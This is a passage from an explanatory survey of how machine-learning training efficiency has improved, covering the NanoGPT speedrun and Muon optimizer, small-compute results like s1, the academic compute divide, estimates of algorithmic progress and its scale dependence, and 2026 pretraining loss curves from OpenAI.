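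The group tested direct preference optimization (DPO) on models with up to 6 billion parameters. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries of Reddit posts with summaries written by people, and rated the DPO summaries better 61% of the time and the RL summaries better 57% of the time. Meta then used DPO for Llama 3, whose largest version has 405 billion parameters. It reported that DPO needed less compute than RL and made the model better at following instructions.

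DPO learns from a fixed collection of answers, so it doesn't provide the trial and error that reasoning models such as R1 depend on. It replaced RL for some preference training, but not for the training that produced the higher scores of 2024 to 2026.

### Muon and the NanoGPT speedrun

The optimizer Muon came out of the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on eight H100 GPUs. Adam, the usual optimizer, adjusts the step size for each parameter separately. Muon treats the parameters of a layer as a matrix, a table of numbers. The change an optimizer makes to a matrix is a sum of independent patterns, each with its own strength. A few patterns usually dominate, so the model learns little from the others.

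Muon makes all the patterns about equally strong. It averages recent gradients, scales the result so that no pattern has a strength above one, and then applies this step five times:

*X* ← 3.4445*X* − 4.7750(*XX*ᵀ)*X* + 2.0315(*XX*ᵀ)²*X*

The effect on the strength *s* of each pattern is

*s* ← 3.4445*s* − 4.7750*s*³ + 2.0315*s*⁵

After five steps, a pattern that started at 0.5 is at 0.77, and one that started at 0.01 is at 0.70. Making them exactly equal would take a much slower calculation, and *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024) found that the remaining differences hardly mattered. Keller Jordan, who runs the contest, took the basic calculation from a paper by Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse. He worked out many of the details in an earlier speed contest on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs that Kingma and Ba had used to test Adam.

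In October 2024, Muon cut the speedrun record from 31.4 minutes to 24.9. A speedrun at the time used about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, close to what Bahdanau and colleagues used for their longest run in 2014. To use Muon in large models, researchers had to add weight decay and adjust the size of the updates. *MuonAll* (2025) describes how they made these changes and then trained Moonlight, a 16-billion-parameter model, on 5.7 trillion tokens. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), developers have since used Muon to pretrain GLM-4.5, GLM-5, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4. These are among the leading Chinese models, and pretraining Kimi K2 took over a million times as much compute as the speedrun.

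Estimates of the benefit vary. *Muon* (2025), a study of the optimizer's trade-offs, reports that Muon needed 48% to 52% of the compute that AdamW, the standard version of Adam, used to reach the same loss. But *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) reports that AdamW beat Muon on two small language models when the two were compared by training time, because Muon's own calculations took more than half of that time. Jordan had reported an overhead of less than 2%, so the gain depends heavily on the software and the size of the job.

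Muon is the clearest recent support for part of Sutskever's second claim. Jordan and his collaborators found a widely useful idea with very little compute, when the largest companies could have run the same experiments thousands of times. Showing that it worked in large models still took training runs that only a company or a very well-funded lab could afford.

### Where the speedrun's gains came from

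Contestants start from the previous record's code. They must reach a loss of 3.28 (a perplexity of about 27) on FineWeb, a public collection of web text. They can't change the text, and they must repeat the run enough times to show that its average loss isn't under the limit by luck.

| Date | Training time | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 minutes | Starting point, from Andrej Karpathy's code |
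| October 2024 | 24.9 minutes | Muon |
| November 2024 | 5.0 minutes | Newly released software for computing attention |
| January 2025 | 3.0 minutes | Several small changes |
| Autumn 2025 | 2.3 minutes | New ideas and engineering |
| March 2026 | 86 seconds | Mostly small changes |
| May 2026 | 81 seconds | A correction to the output of attention |
| June 2026 | 77.5 seconds | Changes found by an automated system |

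The three-minute version trained on 0.73 billion tokens, compared with 10 billion for Karpathy's. The shorter run used about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, as much as AlexNet used in 2012.

METR (2026) sorted the first 77 records, which together made training 31 times faster, by where their ideas came from. Techniques that contestants took directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times faster. Existing ideas that they substantially modified contributed a further factor of 3.0, and ideas invented in the contest a factor of 1.6. New ideas therefore account for only about a seventh of the progress on a logarithmic scale. Their share of the records rose from one of the first 20 to a third of those after January 2025, because contestants had already used most of the published techniques.

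The contest mainly shows how much faster training gets when people carefully combine known methods. Some of the gains depend on this particular model or on eight H100s. Jordan expects some of the tricks not to work at scale, but an early version of the code trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to the level of the largest GPT-2 for $233, compared with $576 for Karpathy's code.

Although the compute is cheap, the labor is expensive. METR (2026) estimated in July, from interviews with two frequent contributors, that each further 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of work, worth roughly $2,400. If every 1% improvement had cost that much from the start, the labor for the first 77 records would have cost more than $800,000.

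The contest also shows failed attempts, which are missing from the histories of AlexNet and the Transformer. *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) describes how three students in a Yale class tried a couple of dozen changes, most of which made the model worse. The one that set a record cut 0.6 seconds, a 0.7% improvement. It took about 15 lines of code and let the model remove the part of attention's output that repeats information a token already carries. The students found the idea in a paper, but their first version still narrowly missed the target loss. The success rate of one in about two dozen is useful for a small lab to know, though most labs want a larger improvement.

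### What AI agents have added

By March 2026, four of the 77 records credited an AI agent alongside a person. *Aster* (2026) reports gains of 0.9% to 1.6% for three of these records. METR rated all four as shallow or moderate, though one agent noticed that the code had been silently ignoring a setting, a bug people had missed for months. In June, Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) reported that an automated system had cut the time from 79.7 to 77.5 seconds.

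The AI company Prime Intellect has run the largest tests. It used a version of the contest in which contestants may change only the optimizer and related settings, and the goal is to use the fewest training steps. In *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 used about 10,000 runs and 14,000 GPU-hours, and their best result was 2,930 steps, against a human record of 2,990. The agents were good at combining and tuning published methods, but they couldn't improve on the baseline when the company required every idea to be new.

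Stronger models did much better in August. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* started 18 models from a baseline of 3,290 steps, without internet access. The best human result by then was 2,600 steps. Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726, which closed 82% of the gap to the human result, but none of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method. The best models stood out mainly because they tested their ideas more carefully.

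Careful testing matters because random variation between runs can look like progress. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) analyzed 310 experiments from eight agent runs. The agents built on 91% of the results they took for improvements, but only 16% of those results really beat the best so far. METR found that the apparent gains by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 in its own tests were only noise. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real gains, but people would have achieved more with the same money once the budget passed a certain point, which was $3,000 at most.

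Companies have released stronger models since August, so agents can probably do more now. Agents may help small groups in particular, since labor is the main cost of this kind of research. But these groups would still depend on the large-scale training that produces the agents.

### s1 and the models behind it

In January 2025, Niklas Muennighoff, who had led the work on repeated data, and colleagues at Stanford and elsewhere released *s1*, a recipe for a reasoning model. They collected 59,000 questions and chose 1,000 that were difficult, varied and well written. They trained an existing model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on written-out reasoning for those questions. To lengthen the model's reasoning, their software added the word "Wait" whenever the model was about to stop.

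Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or about 7 GPU-hours. The model's score on the 2024 AIME problems rose from 27% to 50%, and to 57% with the "Wait" trick. OpenAI's o1-preview had scored 45%. A model trained on all 59,000 questions took 394 GPU-hours and scored 53%, a difference of one problem from 50% because the test has only 30. A model trained on 1,000 questions chosen at random scored 37%.

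The seven GPU-hours leave out most of the compute behind this result. Alibaba had already pretrained the Qwen model on 18 trillion tokens, which took over 100,000 times as much compute, and Google's Gemini generated the written-out reasoning in the training examples. A thousand examples can't teach a model mathematics from scratch. Muennighoff and colleagues showed that Qwen already had much of the necessary knowledge and needed only a little training to use it in long chains of reasoning. This is a useful discovery about pretrained models, and it helps small groups that want a capable model of their own. But s1 followed o1 and imitated Gemini, so it's evidence that copying an advance takes little compute once a large company has made it.

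### A tiny network for puzzles

The Tiny Recursive Model, by contrast, didn't borrow from a language model. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, at Samsung's AI lab in Montreal, described it in *Less is More* (2025). It has about 7 million parameters, less than a thousandth of the number in most large language models. It keeps a draft answer and a set of working notes, both as lists of numbers. A single two-layer network updates the notes six times, then uses them to revise the draft, and the model repeats this cycle many times. This lets it do a long calculation with few parameters, and it can correct errors from early drafts in later ones.

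The model scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2 after about three days of training on four H100s. It outscored several large models of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, although the best large models now solve nearly all of these puzzles. The small model also solved 87% of very hard Sudoku puzzles after training on variations of just 1,000 examples. Of all these cases, it comes closest to the efficient learning that Sutskever wants.

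But each version of the network does one job. The Sudoku version can't solve mazes, and none of them can read a sentence. For ARC, the model learns a separate set of numbers to identify each puzzle, so it has to train on a new puzzle's examples before it can attempt the answer. Jolicoeur-Martineau also turned each puzzle into up to 1,000 variations through changes such as rotating it or swapping its colors, which works because these changes leave an ARC puzzle's logic intact. Nobody knows an equally simple way to produce extra training examples for writing a legal contract or planning an experiment.

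Other researchers have tried to apply this kind of repeated computation to language. HRM-Text, a model with 1 billion parameters, cost about $1,500 to train and did about as well on reasoning tests as open models with 2 to 7 billion. But its developers trained it on instructions and responses, some of them synthetic, instead of ordinary text. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* that this choice of training data makes it hard to tell how much the repetition contributed.

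### Growing a model during training

Chen and colleagues, at New York University and Q Labs, found a method that may be more useful to developers of large models. They start training with a shallow network and add layers partway through. Networks tend to learn simple patterns first, so the early steps may not need the full depth, and the compute saved can be used to train a deeper network later.

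At 10²⁰ FLOP, the growing model needed 1.55 times less compute than a standard Transformer to reach the same loss. At 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, it needed 1.8 times less, and if the fitted curves hold, it would need 2.7 times less at 10²⁵. Hestness and colleagues had found that better methods lower the scaling curve without making it steeper, but this method appears to do both.

The largest model, with 7.4 billion parameters, matched the 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 on a set of benchmarks with about a twentieth of the compute. Growth explains only a small part of this reduction, because a standard Transformer trained with current methods would have needed 1.8 times as much compute as the growing model. The remaining factor of about 11 presumably comes from better text and other improvements since 2020.

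This is the strongest small-compute result of 2026 covered here. The largest run would take roughly 800 hours on one H100, which a university can afford, though the group also had to tune and fit separate curves for each design. It is too early to count the method as a success like Muon, because a developer planning a frontier model would have to rely on the curve at around a million times the compute the group tested.

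### The compute divide

FlashAttention, DPO and s1 all came largely from Stanford, which is not a typical university. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) compares the computing resources of universities and companies more broadly, using data on 650 notable models. Among models in the top quarter for compute at release, the share from academic labs fell from about 65% in the early 2010s to about 10% in the early 2020s. Companies working alone produced 81% of these models in 2022.

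The divide also appears in ordinary research papers. At NeurIPS in 2021, teams with industry authors reported hardware that was on average five times as powerful as other teams' hardware, and about 30% of them had more powerful hardware than the best-equipped academic team. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) cites a finding that 70% of new PhDs in the field go straight to industry, so universities are losing researchers too.

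Besiroglu and colleagues argue that academics have responded by choosing topics that need less compute and by studying models that companies release. Of the 23 new models with over a billion parameters that they count for 2022, 16 came from companies alone and one from universities alone. This division of work fits the cases above. Academics can improve a component or study a finished model, but they can't easily test other ways of training a frontier model.

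### The "Chasing Compute" survey

Less compute doesn't necessarily mean less influence. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined 5,889 papers on large, general-purpose models that eight leading conferences accepted from 2022 to 2024, and surveyed 229 researchers about 312 papers. In the full collection, which also includes rejected papers, academic authors led 4,851 papers and industry authors led 1,425. The median accepted paper used four GPUs, but the average was 46 because a few papers used far more.

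Papers from institutions with more computing power tended to get more citations. The correlation with the number of GPUs was modest, and it was stronger when the group also accounted for GPU speed. The summary on the project page, *Chasing Compute*, instead reports a correlation with acceptance rates, but the evidence for this is thin. Only one of the conferences, ICLR, releases its rejected papers. These used somewhat less compute on average, but the accepted and rejected papers were very similar.

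These correlations can't show that giving a researcher more GPUs would produce better research. Rich, famous institutions have more GPUs, and their papers might attract more citations anyway. Researchers who have already done influential work also find it easier to get compute. Citation counts measure attention, and a paper that introduces a large model may be cited often because many people use the model.

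The data are also incomplete, since only about 17% of the papers report the number of GPUs used. Where Hao and colleagues could compare a paper with its author's answers, 46% of authors had used more GPUs than the paper listed, often for experiments they left out. A study that used four GPUs to adapt Llama counts as a four-GPU project, although Meta had used thousands to train Llama.

The survey shows that researchers publish a great deal of work with little hardware of their own, but it provides very little evidence about the rare ideas that matter most to Sutskever's claim. Half of the papers are about using trained models, and only 13% are about pretraining. Jordan announced Muon, the contest's most important product, in posts and code, so a search of conference papers could miss it. A funding agency could learn more by giving GPU time to a random half of the qualified applicants and comparing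 the two groups' discoveries several years later.

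## 2024 to 2026: whether findings made at small scale carry over

Small groups can rarely check whether a gain they measure, such as the one from Chen and colleagues' growing network, will hold in a frontier model. Since 2024, several teams have measured how gains change with scale.

### How fast methods have improved

The best-known estimate of the overall pace comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 that researchers had tested on the same few collections of English text. They then fitted a version of the Chinchilla formula in which models get more out of each parameter and each token every year:

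effective parameters = *N* × e^(*gY*)

effective tokens = *D* × e^(*hY*)

*Y* is the number of years since a reference date, and *g* and *h* are the rates of improvement. Since compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, the compute needed for a given loss shrinks by a factor of e^(*g*+*h*) a year. In the group's preferred fit, it halves every 8.4 months (95% range 4.5 to 14.3 months), which means it falls about 2.7-fold a year. Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a total gain of around 22,000-fold.

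The formula assumes that a better method saves the same share of compute at every scale. Ho and colleagues also tried formulas in which the exponents changed over time. These fit almost as well, so they could not tell from the data whether gains depend on scale. They warned that their dataset contained no direct evidence of even a 10,000-fold gain, and that recent methods might do little for small models.

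Another problem is that labs with better methods often have more compute too. An Epoch AI overview of such estimates cites an argument by the researcher Parker Whitfill that this could make a measured growth rate up to nine times too high. The overview's author still guesses that the compute needed for a given ability falls about tenfold a year once RL and other later training are included, with an 80% range of 2-fold to 50-fold.

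### Many small changes, one large one

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the individual improvements behind the factor of 22,000, which they date to 2012–2023. They replaced one component at a time in a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss.

The gains were modest. Using AdamW instead of stochastic gradient descent cut the compute by a factor of 1.67. A newer way of encoding word positions cut it by a factor of 1.44, changing where the network rescales its internal values by 1.87, and a newer activation function (the rule each unit applies to its input) by 1.17. Different learning-rate schedules made less than 5% difference.

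These gains also overlapped. The group compared a modern Transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory network), the leading kind of recurrent network before 2017. Multiplying the separate gains, including the Transformer's own, predicted a total of 21.7, but the group measured only 7.9. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The car may run worse than a Model T did because its other parts don't suit the engine, so the swap exaggerates how much engines have improved.

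Gundlach and colleagues then added rough estimates from other papers for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and mixture of experts, a design in which each token uses only some of the network's parameters. This brought the total gain in small models to a factor of about 76, leaving a factor of nearly 300 unexplained.

### How two power laws produce a growing gain

The group's explanation is that the Transformer's advantage grows with compute. They trained Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million on the same kind of web text. After subtracting an estimated floor of 1.9 from the loss, they fitted a power law to each design:

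Transformer: loss above the floor = 86.2 × *C*^−0.093

LSTM: loss above the floor = 39.7 × *C*^−0.067

To find the gain, set the two losses equal and solve for the compute the LSTM would need. Dividing that by the Transformer's compute, *C*, gives:

gain = (39.7/86.2)^(1/0.067) × *C*^(0.093/0.067 − 1) ≈ 9.4 × 10⁻⁶ × *C*^0.388

Every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by about 2.4. If the two exponents were equal, the power of *C* would be zero and the gain would be the same at every scale.

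| Transformer's compute (FLOP) | Loss above the floor | Compute an LSTM would need (FLOP) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 2.80 | 1.5 × 10¹⁷ | 15 |
| 10¹⁸ | 1.83 | 9 × 10¹⁹ | 90 |
| 10²⁰ | 1.19 | 5 × 10²² | 540 |
| 10²² | 0.78 | 3 × 10²⁵ | 3,200 |

The last two rows extrapolate far beyond anything the group trained. The published constants are rounded, so the table only approximates the group's own results, and its last row comes out about twice as high as theirs.

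The other changes hardly affected the slope. A Transformer without the main improvements made since 2017 had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern version's 0.093, and the choice of optimizer made little difference. Hestness and colleagues found that better methods lower the line without making it steeper. That therefore seems right for most improvements, but not for the most important one.

Gundlach and colleagues extended the trends to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which they take as typical of notable models in 2023, and calculated a 3,360-fold total gain. The move from LSTMs to early Transformers contributed a factor of 352, the switch from Kaplan's split between parameters and data to Chinchilla's a factor of 3.7, and everything else a factor of 2.6. The gains from the first two changes depend on scale, and together they make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

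### How reliable the extrapolation is

The total is very uncertain. If the gap between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, with the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP held fixed, the total could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860. Gundlach and colleagues' abstract for ICML, a machine-learning conference, gives 6,930, while the current version of the paper gives 3,360. The final experiments took three days on eight older GPUs. Epoch AI objects that the group extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude.

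The comparison may also be unfair to LSTMs. Researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers well, and nobody has put similar effort into LSTMs since. Gundlach and colleagues tuned the learning rate for both designs, but accept that more thorough tuning might improve the LSTM's slope.

The direction of the result is better supported. When the group lowered the target loss above the floor from 3.4 to 2.5, the measured gain rose from 7.9 to 29, without a long extrapolation. The share of progress that depends on scale may be higher than 88%. Gundlach and colleagues treat mixture of experts as a constant twofold gain, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which its gain grows with compute. The two studies disagree on the size of the gain, with one estimating 7-fold at 10²² FLOP and the other 20-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP.

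### How much came from better text

All of this work compares training methods on the same text, but developers have also improved the text. In September 2026, Patel and Han tried to separate the effects of better methods and better text in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They took a published training recipe and a public collection of text from each year from 2019 to 2025, starting with GPT-2's recipe. The 2019 collection contained web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 collection drew on far more of the web and used a program trained to pick out the most useful text.

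Patel and Han trained models on combinations of recipes and texts, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP each. Losses on different texts aren't comparable, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data improved compute efficiency by a factor of 12.0 and better models by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent. If they multiply, the total is a factor of about 44 in six years, which means the required compute halved every 13 months. This is slower than Ho and colleagues' central estimate but within their range.

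Gundlach and colleagues found that the Transformer was the largest improvement, but Patel and Han's baseline already used one, so their figure of 3.7 covers only later improvements. It is therefore unsurprising that data improvements were larger over those years. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post from February 2026, reaches a similar view with a rough calculation. Karpathy's nanochat matches GPT-2 on a set of benchmarks for about $73, while the original cost $43,000. The post divides this 600-fold saving into 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 8-fold from better data, 5-fold from better learning methods and 2.5-fold from running the hardware more efficiently. These are guesses chosen to fit the total, so they are much weaker evidence than Patel and Han's experiment.

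Patel and Han doubt that their ratio holds for large models. A small model has little capacity, so it benefits when developers remove poor text. A large model can absorb much more, and strict filtering may leave so little text that it has to be trained on the same pages dozens of times. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which Forethought cites, found that the benefit of filtering shrinks as compute grows, until it's best not to filter at all. A small lab that tested a filter only on small models could recommend one that makes a frontier model worse.

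A measure of compute efficiency also undervalues some model improvements. Patel and Han point out that many improvements kept training stable or let developers use more chips, which made it possible to run larger models. They also did not test synthetic data, which the large labs use widely.

### How much compute past discoveries took

A method that helps mainly at large scale may still have come from a small experiment. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), by Sanderson, Foley and colleagues at the University of Chicago, divides improvements into compute-independent ones, which help at every scale, and compute-dependent ones, which help mainly in large models. It puts the Transformer and mixture of experts in the second group. From figures in the original Transformer paper, it estimates the Transformer's gain at 20 to 50.

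They also trained small versions of GPT-2, the larger with about 165 million parameters. Three compute-independent changes (layer normalization, a newer encoding of word positions and FlashAttention) together gave a gain of about 3.5. FlashAttention saves time rather than arithmetic, so this gain isn't directly comparable with Gundlach and colleagues' figures. Josephson (2025), a member of the Chicago group, concluded in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that researchers had needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate the biggest advances.

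Critics replied that the group's main examples, the Transformer, mixture of experts and multi-query attention, had taken little compute to develop. The final runs in the papers that introduced them used around 10¹⁹ FLOP, a few hours on one H100, and the inventors had probably found them with 5 to 100 times less. Critics also objected to the group's test of multi-query attention, the only compute-dependent change it tried. The group measured the method's effect on training loss, but developers use it to save memory when a model answers, and they can calculate that saving without training a model.

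The critics have the stronger argument about discovery, and Sanderson and colleagues acknowledge that researchers may first find compute-dependent ideas in small experiments. But three famous successes are a biased sample, because large gains are the easiest to notice in a small test. Josephson also argues that people underestimate how large a "small" experiment can be at a leading lab, where a preliminary one may use dozens or hundreds of H100s. That is much less compute than a frontier run uses, but more than most university groups can use.

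*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) covers a broader sample of 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3, and adds up the compute used in the experiments that introduced each one.

| Innovation | Year | Compute in the original experiments (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding, a way to split text into tokens | 2015 | 9 × 10¹⁸ |
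| Transformer | 2017 | 4 × 10¹⁹ |
| FlashAttention | 2022 | 6 × 10²⁰ |
| DeepSeek's version of mixture of experts | 2024 | 1.2 × 10²³ |
| Predicting several tokens at once | 2024 | 3.9 × 10²³ |

About half of the 36 ideas would have been possible with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, and about half with hardware no more powerful than eight H100s. This supports the view that researchers with little compute can produce ideas that frontier developers use. Academic groups introduced seven of the 36.

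The half that used less compute is mostly older, though. Of the eight innovations from 2024, seven used more than 6 × 10²² FLOP, or roughly 40,000 hours on one H100. Excluding innovations that needed almost no training, the compute used per innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year. Frontier training runs grew fivefold a year, so the compute needed for an innovation has shrunk relative to that used for the largest models. But it has still grown faster than chip performance per dollar, which Barnett says rises about 30% a year, so a group with a fixed budget falls behind.

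Barnett counts the compute that researchers used, which may be more than they needed, because those with large clusters have little reason to stop at the smallest convincing experiment. But his totals leave out failed attempts, most of the later tests at larger scale and everything that companies keep secret. The growth rate may mean that ideas are getting harder to find, or only that researchers have more chips.

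### Why the same improvement can have two sizes

Even a company that can run every test has to choose how to measure a gain. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, shows this with made-up numbers. Suppose a company trains its best model of 2025 with 10²⁵ FLOP and its best model of 2026 with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and newer methods. The company calculates that the 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the 2026 model:

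gain at the new scale = 10²⁶ / (3 × 10²⁵) = 3.3

Now suppose it trains a smaller model with the 2026 methods, using only 10²⁵ FLOP. The 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match this one:

gain at the old scale = (2.5 × 10²⁵) / 10²⁵ = 2.5

Both calculations are correct. The first includes an advantage that the new methods had only because the company also bought more compute. The second estimates what the methods would have achieved without the extra compute. If the same difference recurred every year for five years, the total gain would be about 410 by the first measure and about 98 by the second.

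Davidson wants to know whether AI systems that do research could keep improving AI without more chips, and the second measure is the right one for that question. He thinks the two measures are fairly close in practice, because companies probably compare their methods with those of a few months earlier, and compute grows by a limited amount in that time. The gap is much larger when researchers compare today's methods with much older ones. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts Transformers gains about 63% a year in efficiency over LSTMs, while its gain over ordinary Transformers stays twofold. Claims that algorithms improve several-fold a year are therefore weak evidence of how much a group with a fixed budget will gain next year.

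### What a small group can test

Some ideas, like FlashAttention, need almost no training runs because they don't change what the model computes. A quarter of the innovations Barnett studied used a negligible amount of training compute for reasons like this. But many of that quarter were ways to spread training over large clusters, and testing those takes a large cluster, if only briefly. Work on one of them used hardware equal to nearly 500 H100s.

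One careful comparison is enough to measure a gain that stays the same across model sizes, but, as Forethought points out, nobody knows in advance whether a gain will. A group therefore needs to test an idea on at least a few model sizes, tuning the settings separately for each. It also needs to test the idea together with current methods, because improvements overlap.

Detecting an improvement that grows with scale takes a longer series of runs, but the series can take little compute if the effect is strong. By the formula above, the Transformer's gain over an LSTM would rise from 6-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP to 15-fold at 10¹⁶ and 37-fold at 10¹⁷. The LSTM run needed to confirm the last figure would take under three hours on one H100. A group could learn from such a series that the Transformer was worth testing at larger scale, but not whether the eventual gain would be in the hundreds or the tens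 of thousands.

Fitting a curve works much less well when the trend changes direction. Gundlach and colleagues derived a formula for the gain from replacing Kaplan's split of the training budget with Chinchilla's, using Hoffmann and colleagues' published constants. It gives these values:

| Compute (FLOP) | Gain from Chinchilla's split |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 2.6 |
| 10¹⁷ | 1.5 |
| 10¹⁹ | 1.0 |
| 10²² | 3.4 |
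| 10²⁴ | 18 |

A group with enough compute for runs up to 10¹⁹ FLOP would have seen the gain shrink to nothing and might reasonably have dropped the idea. Only larger runs, or an explanation of why the two recommendations differed, would have helped. Pearce and Song later found such an explanation in how Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters.

Small tests can also overstate a change's benefit at large scale. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, as saying that many changes "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." A series of small runs may show that a gain shrinks with scale and save a company an expensive mistake. Curves fitted to such runs can therefore replace many of the medium-sized runs that developers would otherwise use to choose among ideas. But a company about to spend hundreds of millions of dollars still needs a larger run to check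 that the trend continues for the idea it chose.

Researchers may not be able to test a reinforcement learning (RL) idea on a small model at all, because the model may solve too few problems to learn from. Forethought also cites evidence that small models level off well below larger ones. Nobody has yet measured how RL improvements change with scale as cleanly as Gundlach and colleagues did for pretraining. A small group can avoid having a model too weak to learn by starting from a capable one that a company has released, as s1 did.

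## 2026: pretraining loss falls faster

Large companies run full-scale tests that small groups can't afford, but they rarely publish the results. On 22 November 2026, however, Pachocki released OpenAI's pretraining loss for 13 base models (models that have finished pretraining but not RL). Anthropic published its own curve on 4 December. At both companies, loss appears to have fallen faster in 2026 than before.

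Pachocki wants companies to agree on common limits, based on loss and other measures, and to cross each one only when they are good enough at understanding and monitoring AI. According to Lorica's summary, Anthropic replied that a limit on pretraining would push companies to get more out of RL, which has safety problems of its own.

### Thirteen models on OpenAI's own code

OpenAI tested all the models on the same sample of its internal code. Since that code isn't public, no model should have memorized it from the web. Lockwood, in *GPT 4.5*, quotes an OpenAI researcher who called the codebase the company's best held-out text and said "we joke that a model is its monorepo loss". (A monorepo is a single store for a company's code.)

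*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes* (Aubard, 2026) gives the same figures and a loss of about 0.76 for an unnamed later model. OpenAI says that model began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics.

Pretraining loss changed little between GPT-4 (March 2023) and GPT-5.2 (December 2025), except with GPT-4.5, a larger model from February 2025. Mowshowitz finds that GPT-4.5 scored about as well as GPT-5.5, which came out more than a year later. The lasting decline began with GPT-5.3 in February 2026.

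Cotra, Denain and their METR colleague Tom Cunningham fitted the trend with two straight lines that meet in that month. Loss fell by 0.022 a year before it and by 0.156 a year after it, which is 7.1 times as fast. They left out an unreleased internal model with an even lower loss. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that other ways of fitting the trend make the later decline four to ten times as fast.

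The ratio varies so much because the earlier slope is close to zero. If loss had fallen by 0.04 a year before 2026, the new slope would be only four times as steep. A straight line also fits the earlier years poorly, since loss dropped by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and then hardly changed. The yearly fall of 0.156 is therefore more informative than the factor of seven.

### What a fall from 0.91 to 0.76 means

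A loss can be turned back into a typical probability for the correct next token:

typical probability = e^(−loss)

At a loss of 0.91 this is 40%, and at 0.76 it is 47%. The improvement for one token looks small, but it multiplies over a passage. For 100 tokens, perhaps ten lines of code, the better model gives the actual text a probability higher by a factor of

e^(100 × (0.91 − 0.76)) = e^15 ≈ 3.3 million

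Both probabilities are still tiny, because programmers could have written the passage in a huge number of ways. GPT-4 could compress the passage to about 131 bits and the later model to about 110, which is 16% fewer.

The average also doesn't show where a model improves. Suppose that 80 of the 100 tokens are brackets, indentation and repeated names that both models predict almost perfectly. The whole gain then comes from the other 20 tokens, each of which the better model assigns a probability of about 2% instead of 1%. Those are the tokens where the programmer had to decide something, which may be why a small change in average loss can accompany a large change in ability.

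Nobody has a formula relating loss to abilities. Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that no one had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, but this is a guess from past experience. At the 2026 rate, loss would fall from 0.76 to that range in about five months.

### Why capability scores show no matching break

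If better text prediction makes models more capable, benchmark scores should also have started rising faster in early 2026. The ECI didn't show this at first. Epoch AI gives GPT-5 a score of 150.0 in August 2025, GPT-5.2 Pro 155.1 in December and GPT-5.4 Pro 158.6 in March 2026, so scores rose by 14.7 points a year before December and 15.1 after it. March is too soon after the break to tell, but the trend was still straight in November. The METR Capability Index has no break at that point either.

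Techkoll reports that three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, suggested a reason on 5 December. Models differ both in how well they predict text and in how well they use a long answer. Both indices let models write at length, so a company can raise its scores by improving either ability. OpenAI's o3 outscored GPT-4o by a wide margin, although their pretraining loss was roughly the same. If the researchers are right, OpenAI's gains in 2024 and 2025 came mostly from better use of long answers. For scores to keep rising at the same rate in 2026 while pretraining contributed more, better use of long answers must have contributed less.

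Some evidence fits this explanation. In Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 61 on a general index, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol, but used fewer tokens. On a coding index it scored two points higher with a third of the tokens. If an index doesn't limit how much a model writes, reaching the same answer in fewer steps doesn't raise the score. But RL can also train a model to write less, so these results don't show that a better base model was responsible. The METR researchers offered their explanation only as a possibility, in a note that had less review than METR's full reports.

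A test with a fixed number of tokens would help check this explanation. If the explanation is right, OpenAI's scores on the test should have barely improved while the loss was flat, then risen faster in 2026.

### Anthropic's curve

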